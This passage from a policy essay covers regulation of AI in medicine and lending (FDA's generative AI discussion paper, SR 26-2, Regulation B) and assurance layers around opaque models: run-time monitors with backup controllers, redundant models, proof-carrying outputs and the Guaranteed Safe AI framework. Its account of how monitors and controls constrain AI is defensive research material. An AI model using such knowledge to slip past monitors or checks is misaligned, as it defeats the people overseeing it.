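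An opaque model that quotes a published guideline may fit FDA's guidance better than a transparent one based on new evidence. For example, if a hospital builds a simple scorecard from its own unpublished records, anyone can read it, but a doctor has no accepted source to compare it with. Covington notes that FDA has not explained how it will treat tools that rely on new data or proprietary algorithms.

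Checking a justification also has limits. The doctor can confirm that the label rules out metformin, but would not learn from the explanation that the program had overlooked an interaction between two other drugs. FDA also thinks a clinician may not have time for an independent review when a decision is urgent, so software for time-critical decisions may remain under device rules. As Covington points out, FDA has not said in its guidance how any of this applies to AI, which leaves makers of medical chatbots for doctors uncertain about which rules apply to them.

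For now many companies keep their generative AI tools out of the FDA-regulated market. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing administrative work or following up on established guidelines. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users wellness recommendations, and said the feature did not require an application to FDA. This resembles the relocation objection on a small scale, because the companies avoid the regulated market by choosing a different job for the software and can use the same model for it.

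### FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It has no legal force. FDA states on the paper's page that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority for the ideas in it. Formal policy could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

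FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices opens with a grid for judging risk. One axis measures what the software does, from giving general information, through directing someone to act, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose ranks high, although the software only provides information and the patient adjusts the dose. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection ranks lower than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not move it lower on the grid.

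Neither axis measures whether anyone can interpret the model. FDA does consider whether users can check the output, and it treats a measurement as riskier when they can't. It also suggests that software for patients may deserve a higher rating than the same software for doctors.

FDA then asks how to test a product that accepts any question and may answer it differently each time. Its model is the training of doctors, who can't be examined on every possible case either. A company would begin with benchmarks, large sets of test cases that need no patients, in ten areas that FDA lists. In one, testers would try to lure the software outside its approved purpose, and software that refused too many proper questions would also fail. Another covers dose calculations, unit conversions and implausible values, and might reveal a misheard glucose reading. Others cover repeated runs, paraphrased questions,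 and performance across accents and levels of literacy.

The company would then confirm the results under realistic conditions. It might run the software on past patient records, alongside normal care with the outputs hidden from staff, or, if the risk was high enough, in a full clinical study.

All of this would apply to the product that patients or doctors use, "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to the paper as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The law firm WSGR explains that this is because instructions to the model, the documents it retrieves, its safeguards and the interface design can all change how the product performs. A frontier developer therefore could not get clearance for its customers by scoring well on medical benchmarks. A weakness in the model would not necessarily keep a product off the market either, because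 the device maker could correct for it with fixed rules or a checker. The paper thus gives device makers a reason to improve the assurance layer before they ask a supplier for a different model.

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which advises device makers and so has an interest in cheaper applications, welcomes the idea. It argues that a study before launch measures one frozen version, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Any harm would fall on patients who used the product before monitoring found the fault. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make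 sure their products keep working but that "that's not always happening".

Monitoring matters more for these products because the supplier may update the underlying model even when the device maker has changed nothing. EASA avoids this problem in its March 2024 guidance by accepting only models with frozen weights. FDA instead asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, whether through repeated benchmarks, technical controls or contracts with the supplier.

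### A confidential file on the model

The proposal that would affect frontier developers most directly concerns the information they might give FDA about their models. A company that builds a device on someone else's model may know little about how the supplier trained it. FDA already lets suppliers submit confidential information about a component in a master file. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that drugs have a similar arrangement. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to reveal its recipe to drug companies, but FDA needs the recipe to assess a drug that comes in the capsule.

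The discussion paper raises the idea of a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File on the same lines. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a note by a health law firm, it could include:

- the model's architecture and the sources of its training data
- known limitations, ways in which the model fails, and results on medical benchmarks, including results for subgroups of patients
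- safeguards, commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to the file without seeing its contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

FDA notes that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer would hand over some of its most valuable secrets, even if only to a regulator, and would get no clearance in return. FDA also has no obvious way to require disclosure, since it has acknowledged in a paper for its advisory committee that foundation models "may not themselves be medical devices". Innolitics suggests that a developer might still share this information because doing so would make its customers' applications easier and might win business from rivals that did not.

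Even a popular scheme would put little pressure on model design, because a developer could describe an end-to-end architecture in the file without changing it. The commitments about updates would require more, such as advance notice of changes, but those are terms of service and do not affect how the model works inside.

FDA took comments until 19 October, and by November it had received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that the devices' makers are best placed to evaluate them. In most cases the maker would be the company that sells the device, which may be a small firm using a frontier developer's model.

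No comment from a frontier developer was found, though one could easily have been missed among so many. The nearest thing to the industry's view is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which draws on feedback from foundation model providers, device makers and hospitals. The Chamber wants FDA to test how well a product does a specific medical task and to drop the broader notion of competency. It supports a risk grid but fears that small differences in category could lead to large differences in regulatory burden, so that manufacturers "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The Chamber is referring to the design of devices. For instance, a company might make an app that displays a glucose trend but doesn't recommend a dose, and that app could run on the same language model as one that does.

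## What bank regulators and lenders require of models

A US lender that rejects an applicant must give the actual reasons for its decision, so it has to know something about how its model works. Medical advice software can just offer a sound justification. Bank supervisors also press banks to understand and test their models, though in April 2026 they relaxed that demand and excluded generative AI from it.

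### The reasons in a refusal letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives a lender 30 days to notify a refused applicant and entitles the applicant to the specific principal reasons. A letter that mentions only internal policy or a failing score doesn't comply. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The same duty applies when a lender charges a higher rate, according to the *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) from FinRegLab, a research group that studies financial technology.

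Even a readable scorecard leaves the lender some choice about which reason the letter cites first. The earlier card gives 4 points for each year in the job and 3 for each year at the address, up to ten years each. An applicant with six years in the job and four at the address falls 16 points below the maximum for the job and 18 below it for the address, so the letter would cite the address first. The commentary's examples instead compare the applicant with an average. If people who just passed averaged nine years in the job and six at the address, the shortfalls would be 12 and 6, and the letter would cite the job first.

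For models that don't simply add up points, lenders often use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 5% for someone with low card balances and no missed payments, 10% with high balances only, 15% with a missed payment only, and 40% with both. An applicant with both is 35 percentage points above the 5% baseline. If we add the balances first, they account for 5 points and the missed payment for 30. If we add the missed payment first, it accounts for 10 and the balances for 25. Averaging the two orders gives 20 points to the missed payment and 15 to the balances, so the missed payment is listed first in the letter.

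These figures come from the lender's actual model, so they avoid the flaw of explaining a simpler stand-in. They still depend on which applicant the lender chooses as the starting point, and when many factors are correlated, the calculation may require combinations that no real person has, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. FinRegLab recommends that lenders validate an explanation technique in the setting where they will use it. A lender can therefore meet the duty with an opaque model if the model works from a list of named factors and the lender can defend its method for ranking them.

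For three years the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took a firm public position on this. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned them against ticking the nearest item on the bureau's sample form when it did not match the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to write more than "purchasing history".

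The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit statement that some models are too opaque to use, along with much of the expectation that it would act on that view. The National Consumer Law Center counted 67 documents withdrawn that day and advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using them in court (NCLC, 2025). A revision of the equal credit rules was on its way in June 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*. The bureau's proposal of November 2025 dealt with discrimination claims and special lending programmes and did not propose changes to the notice rules.

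From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when AI plays a part in decisions about customers, show people all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This makes the inputs visible without changing the model.

### The supervisors' retreat

For fifteen years the main US guidance on models in banking was SR 11-7, issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under it, banks were expected to keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff validate them, and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the knowledge and standing to get a model changed. It also called for a review of every model at least once a year, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's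 *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance. SR 11-7 was formally non-binding, but it referred to "supervisory expectations", and banks could not be sure what would happen if they ignored it.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. SR 26-2 sets no timetable for validation. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may also need it. They state that failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance "alone" will not draw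 criticism, and a footnote in SR 26-2 has a similar effect. Supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk, but a bank that skips a recommended test has little to fear unless the model loses money or leads to a violation of law.

SR 26-2 still mildly favors simple models, since the agencies say that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity. More complex models also need more testing, which costs money. But the agencies allow for models whose theory is hard to evaluate. To assess whether such a model is soundly designed, a bank may find it more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Interpretability is one option among several, and a bank can apply such measures to a finished neural network. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to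 its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to its third footnote, such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. A bank that uses a language model still has to decide who is responsible for it, how to test it and when to switch it off, but the agencies give no standard for doing so. A large bank should validate a scorecard built with logistic regression, which counts as a "model" because statistical theory underlies its weights, but the guidance wouldn't cover a language model that gave an opinion on the same applicant. Banks had asked for a smaller change. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association asked regulators to clarify how the existing guidance applied to AI and argued against a comprehensive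 overhaul (CBA, 2025).

The agencies promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, examiners were privately asking banks about their AI use but were not yet prescriptive, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The request was still only planned on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and apparently had not appeared when the OCC acted alone in November.

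On 4 November, OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing generative and agentic AI, including in credit decisions. (It calls the technology "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order now requires.) The framework suggests rating a use by what could go wrong and how much the system may do unsupervised, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the AI. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. An inspectable design does not automatically lower the risk rating. Explainability is among the factors a bank may weigh, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the OCC warns that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. But the law firm stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or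 enforceable standards for banks.

### What a bank can ask of its supplier

A bank that buys a model cannot inspect it as freely as one it built. Under SR 11-7, banks were to obtain evidence from the vendor about how it developed the product, validate the product independently, and have a plan in case the vendor withdrew it. The agencies accepted that a vendor might keep its code secret, in which case the bank could rely more on testing. SR 26-2 is less demanding. In it, the agencies acknowledge that a bank may never see the code, data or method, and they describe sound practice as understanding the model's design, development data and performance, then monitoring its results. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the contingency plan is no longer an explicit requirement.

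This weakens one route by which banks might have influenced frontier developers. If the old text had clearly covered language models, every large bank would have had the same reason to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for evidence about design and training data. Under the present text, each bank decides for itself what to ask, and a supplier can refuse without putting the bank in breach of any rule. Banks may still ask, because a faulty model can cost them money whatever supervisors say.

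Britain defines models more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest UK banks, published *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* in 2023, and the principles took effect in May 2024. SR 26-2 defines a model by its "quantitative estimates", while the British definition also covers qualitative outputs. A language model's written assessment of a borrower could therefore count as a model's output in the UK, and the authority made no exception for generative AI. The authority also suggests that banks consider interpretability and explainability when they rate a model's complexity, and a higher rating brings closer validation. UK banks therefore have more reason than US banks to prefer an interpretable model, although they may still use an opaque one if they do the extra validation.

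### Whether readable credit models predict worse

How strongly these rules favour inspectable designs depends on what a lender loses by using one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that lenders often lose nothing. In her view, an explanation of a black box can't be wholly faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would be a copy of it, and one that doesn't match is wrong for some people. Her case for readable models is that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, and if so, some of them are probably simple.

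Rudin had tried this in 2018, in a contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Contestants received 23 features for each of about 10,000 people with home equity credit lines and had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The organisers wanted a black box and an explanation of it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model, which grouped the features into small scorecards and combined their results. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Joanna Radin reported that its accuracy was within one percentage point of the best neural network's, a difference that could be due to chance.

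The contest data had too few records to reliably show a smaller gap. A team that holds back a fifth of the records for testing has about 2,000 people, and an accuracy near 70% measured on that many people has a standard error of about one percentage point. Large lenders have millions of records and care about much smaller differences. On a $10 billion portfolio, a model that reduces annual losses from 3.0% to 2.9% saves $10 million a year.

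Later comparisons mostly support Rudin on data that comes in tables. The usual readable competitor is a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each factor and adds the curves up:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of default. The last sum covers pairs of factors that matter in combination, and developers keep only a few pairs. In the example with balances and missed payments, the two single-factor effects alone would predict a risk of about 27% for the applicant with both problems. The actual risk was 40%, so the model needs one pair term to make up the difference. A loan officer can read that term as a four-cell table.

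*InterpretML* (Nori and colleagues, 2019) compared a model of this kind with common alternatives using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Additive model with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
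| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

Neither task is credit scoring, and the additive model's developers ran the test. On the income task, the additive model matched the boosted trees, and the plain regression scored about two points lower. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) reports a much larger test of seven additive models and seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets, which found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

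Lenders favour boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees, and constraints can make these models easier to read. One constraint rejects any split that would lower the predicted risk as missed payments rise, with everything else equal. This prevents refusals that would make no sense to the applicant. If risk really does move in only one direction as missed payments rise, the constraint reduces accuracy only slightly and may remove noise. The lender can also limit each tree to two successive questions, so that no branch involves more than two factors. The whole sum can then be regrouped exactly into curves and two-way tables like those of an additive model. A full-depth tree model with only the first constraint is more sensible than an unconstrained one but not much easier to read.

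For years, deep networks had little advantage on tabular data, though this may be changing. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) introduced TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform an ensemble of the strongest existing methods tuned for four hours. A small lender with few past loans might now give up some accuracy by insisting on a readable model. The result is less relevant to a big bank with millions of rows, where the older methods have plenty to learn from.

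### Why the result stops at tables

None of this carries over to language. Rudin's claim was strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a loan table. People have already chosen what to record about each borrower, such as income and missed payments, and each column carries much of its information alone. The records also omit most of what causes default, such as illness or redundancy the following year. That puts a low limit on every model's accuracy, and simple models can get close to it.

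A letter from an applicant isn't divided into columns like a loan table. An additive model that counts words gives "I was promoted, not fired" and "I was fired, not promoted" the same score, because they contain the same words. Adding terms for pairs of words helps little, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 1.25 billion pairs and about 20 trillion triples, and the meaning of a long letter may depend on sentences that are pages apart. Agent tasks differ even more from loan tables, since the output is a long series of actions, each of which changes what the system sees next. The ceiling on performance is also much higher, since a program either works or doesn't, and more capable models have kept solving problems that weaker ones could not. The performance lost by making a language model inspectable therefore has to be measured on language models.

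The duty to give reasons raises the same difficulty. A lender whose model uses 23 named features can calculate how much each one contributed to a refusal. It could do the same for each word in a file that a language model read, but an applicant couldn't use a reason like "the word 'since' in paragraph two".

Banks have so far used language models mainly to search policies, draft documents, write code and answer customers, rather than to make lending decisions. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that foundation models made up 17% of AI uses, and only 2% of all AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The OCC included credit decisions in its framework, which suggests that it expects banks to go further, but no large US bank appears to have said publicly that a language model approves or refuses its consumer credit applications.

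Racial bias is a further reason for caution. Bowen and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), gave a commercial language model real mortgage applications and varied the stated race. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants for the same approval rate. Instructing the model to avoid bias removed most of the gap in approvals. The model is now old, and a bank would not normally give a model the applicant's race, but other data can stand in for it. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

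A more likely arrangement resembles UpDoc's insulin app, with a language model that reads documents and a scorecard that decides. The model might take an applicant's income from a bank statement and pass the figure to the scorecard. If it misreads $5,200 as $2,500, the denial letter will correctly report that the scorecard refused the application for low income, even though the applicant's income isn't low. The applicant could catch this error by using Colorado's right to see and correct the data, but not by reading the scorecard, however clear it is.

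The same arrangement can also hide a language model's judgement inside a score. A bank could ask the model to rate, from 0 to 10, how well an applicant's letter explains a gap in employment, and multiply the rating by 3 to get the points for the scorecard. An applicant rated 2 would get 24 points fewer than the maximum, and the refusal letter might cite "insufficient explanation of employment gap". The lender did score that factor, and Regulation B doesn't require it to say why the rating was 2. A court might find the reason too vague. If it didn't, the refusal letter would be lawful and the scorecard readable, but an opaque model would still have made part of the decision.

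## Placing checks around an end-to-end model

A bank can put an assurance layer around a language model by having the model read documents and leaving the decision to a scorecard. Engineers can also let a model act until a simpler controller has to take over, or require it to produce a proof that its output is correct. None of these methods changes the model's architecture, so a supplier can sell the same model for regulated and unregulated uses.

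### Fixed rules with a model as the interface

UpDoc's insulin app also leaves the decision to fixed rules, and a payment assistant could work the same way. Suppose a customer says, "Send my sister two hundred for the plumber." A language model fills in a form with the payee, the amount and the date. An ordinary program then checks that the payee is on the customer's saved list and that the day's payments stay under £500. It reads the form back to the customer in wording that programmers wrote and sends the money once the customer agrees. The model has no access to the payment system.

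Engineers can prove, without knowing anything about the model, that this assistant can send no more than £500 a day from the account, and only to saved payees. They can't prove that the money goes to the right person. If the customer has saved two sisters as payees and the model picks the wrong one, the form passes every rule, and only the customer can catch the mistake. The confirmation also has to come from the program that holds the form, because a language model that wrote its own could name one sister while the form named the other.

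The bank could give the same sentence to two models and stop whenever their forms differ. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the arithmetic for redundant parts: if each part fails at most once in $n$ cases and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in $n^2$. Two models that each misread one instruction in 1,000 would both misread one in a million. But independence is hard to achieve, because both models receive the same mumbled "fifteen" and, if trained on much the same text, may misread it the same way.

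### Handing over to a simpler controller

Fixed rules work when someone can write down the whole decision. For steering a vehicle or balancing a power grid, a neural network may do better than any rule engineers can write, but they can't prove much about the network. Run-time assurance lets them use the network anyway. Ammann describes such a system as a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, which engineers certify as a whole.

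Take a driverless tram that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. A neural network drives, and the backup controller does nothing except brake. The monitor checks the tram every $T$ seconds. It must assume that the network will do the worst thing possible before the next check, which is to accelerate as hard as the motor allows. If $v$ is the speed, $a$ the greatest acceleration and $b$ the braking rate, the network may stay in charge as long as the distance $d$ to the obstacle satisfies

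$$d \;\ge\; vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the distance the tram could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. With a check every half second, acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and braking of 2, the limit is about 115 metres. The monitor switches control from the network to the brakes at the first check that finds the obstacle closer than that. The argument uses three numbers about the tram and none about the network, so it holds whether the network has a hundred weights or hundreds of billions.

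The proof does depend on those three numbers. If wet rails cut the braking rate by half, the tram could still be moving at more than 14 metres per second when it reached the obstacle. The proof also depends on the sensors. If the system finds obstacles with a second neural network and that network misses one, the monitor will not intervene. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors to check at run time whether the proof's assumptions still hold, and to trigger the backup before an assumption fails. Their example is a self-driving car that leaves the conditions it was designed for. The backup would then have to satisfy only a smaller core of safety rules.

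The backup also needs a safe state it can reach. A tram can stop almost anywhere, but nobody can safely switch off a car's controller in moving traffic, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. For a general-purpose model working as an agent, the usual fallback is to halt. Halting is safe while the agent is editing copies of files, but it doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent, and no simple controller could finish a half-written contract.

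### Outputs that carry a proof

With proof-carrying outputs, people or software first write a specification in a formal language. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker verifies each step of the proof. If a step fails, the checker returns an error and the model tries again. Engineers deploy only the program that passes, and they can then switch the model off.

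Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because nonsense does no harm when the checker rejects every invalid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that the checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Readers can trust the result without reading those lines if they trust the checker and confirm that the final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any integer $n$ greater than 2.

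Specifications for software are rarely so short or so easy to get right. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts patients by urgency, and the specification requires only that each patient on the list be at least as urgent as the next. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it. The specification must also require the list to contain exactly the patients who were entered. Even then, it doesn't ensure that the urgency scores are right.

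Errors can also occur outside the part of a system that the proof covers. Ten AI agents built and proved a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, according to kirancodes.me. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes a later test, done with Claude's help, that ran the program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two bugs outside the boundary of the proofs, including one in the supporting software that runs Lean programs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue, as Ammann does, that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to specifications and assumptions. Their employer sells help with specifications and assumptions, but the zlib case supports their argument.

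### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues put these methods into a common framework. Their paper has 17 authors, including Russell, Ammann and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
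- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

In the tram example, the world model is the equations of motion with the limits on acceleration and braking, the specification is that the tram never touches the obstacle, and the verifier is whoever or whatever checks the argument. The sorted list example needs no world model because its specification covers only inputs and outputs. A requirement that no patient come to harm needs one because it concerns what happens after the program produces its output.

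"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. World models range from no model, through black-box simulators and models that human experts have fully audited, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete statement of everything people might want. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and the paper calls for level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Standardised test sets are at level 2, so the benchmarks in the FDA's discussion paper would rank low.

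The framework does not require the AI to be interpretable or built in a particular way. It does require a readable world model, because people have to audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that the world model is often easier to make readable than the AI, much as the rules of chess are far simpler than any strategy that plays well, but they leave the question to experiment. If they are right, a regulator who wants strong guarantees has less reason to ask for an inspectable AI design, because a readable model of the aircraft or the power grid would be enough.

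### Objections to the framework

The most obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Nathan Labenz, interviewing Dalrymple for the 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast *Alignment with Awakening*, said the method seemed to move the uncertainty from the AI to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

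This answer is correct, but it requires a very accurate model. Suppose a model of a power grid has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any hour. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the guarantee of no errors drops to 42%. A 99% guarantee would require an error chance of about one in 870,000 per hour, or roughly one error in a century. Nobody can confirm such a low rate by watching the grid, so confidence in the model would have to come from physics.

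Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. But people might still be unable to read the AI's model. The group's better reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and in a world model those assumptions are at least written down. In the interview, Dalrymple added that the best scientific theories are short even when the designs and proofs built on them are too long for anyone to follow. People could therefore audit the assumptions, though Dalrymple thought this might take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists.

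Human behaviour is harder to model than a grid. The paper doubts that a model of people could be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to a general AI. It suggests describing a set of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them. This works for the tram, where a pedestrian can move only so fast in any direction. It would work badly for a chatbot that gives advice, because a set wide enough to cover every possible reaction would include people hurting themselves, and the proof would fail.

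The other main objection is that nobody can write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the recipient, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The specification could instead forbid advice that the model itself believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of the network, so the model would again have to be readable. Simpler rules can have bad effects. A rule that a health chatbot must never mention a dose would stop it from recommending a lethal one, but also from correcting a patient who was about to take one.

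The paper replies that engineers can often specify the whole system when they can't specify its parts. A collision, for example, is easy to define even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The paper adds that AI can help to write and criticise specifications, and that some useful ones are easy, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesiser must never make certain pathogens. These replies are convincing for machines that do physical harm, because a collision is an event with a time and a place, but they help much less with advice. The paper also points out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too. But a human tester can often recognise bad advice without a definition of it, so ordinary testing is still possible when there is no specification to verify against.

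### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme that Ammann now directs, is probably the closest test of the idea that success in regulated niches could change how everyone uses frontier AI.

Ammann's predecessor, Dalrymple, designed the programme in 2024 to refute three claims by sceptics. The first was that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. A track called Scaffolding would answer it with a language for models and specifications and a proof checker. The second was that an AI system proven to meet its specification could not compete economically. The machine learning track would answer it by producing a controller with proven safety bounds that outperformed uncertified ones in simulation. The third was that customers would choose mainstream AI anyway, so an applications track would get an organisation to run a verified system in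 production.

The programme used game theory to argue that work on a power grid could affect the whole industry. In Dalrymple's model, the major players decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period has passed. They consider how many years this would take and how much of AI's economic value they could still collect. Dalrymple thought most people at the time would have guessed about 30 years and 3% of the value. At those figures, no player wants the restriction even if all the others accept it. The programme aimed to change those guesses to about 13 years and 6%, which would make the choice a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

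The machine learning track was also the only part that would have altered a frontier model. The plan was to adapt one, for example by fine-tuning it or training a smaller network to imitate it, until the result was easy to verify. The change would have applied to a copy, not to the model the developer sold to everyone else.

ARIA planned to give the track's £18 million to a single non-profit body, and it offered up to five teams funding to spend three and a half months on full proposals. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA how the track had ended. Close to the deadline, Dalrymple had told colleagues that the competition would more likely than not produce no winner, because frontier models would soon have the abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed. The money went to the tools instead. The cancellation also ended the planned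 comparison between certified and uncertified controllers, which would have been the most direct test of whether verified systems can compete.

Dalrymple announced in April 2026 that he was leaving the programme, and in the podcast interview later that year he explained the loss of faith in consensus more bluntly than ARIA has. The plan had assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt its method or an equivalent one. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported on a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Dalrymple thinks the mere prospect of that project succeeding rules out a joint slowdown, but a narrower agreement between the US and China to restrict misuse still seems possible to him.

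Under Ammann, the programme runs until the end of 2027 and has started with cybersecurity. It pays teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each product. The precedent is HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its verified components, which included seL4 (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

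ARIA gave up on early consensus before it had a demonstration, so we can't learn from its experience how governments or AI companies would have reacted to a successful one. ARIA's decision is still evidence against relying on the niche strategy, since the people who knew the plan best no longer thought a demonstration would change enough minds in time. The influence the programme did record ran from the general market to the niche, when progress in frontier models ended its specialised track.

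### Proofs for 123 software libraries

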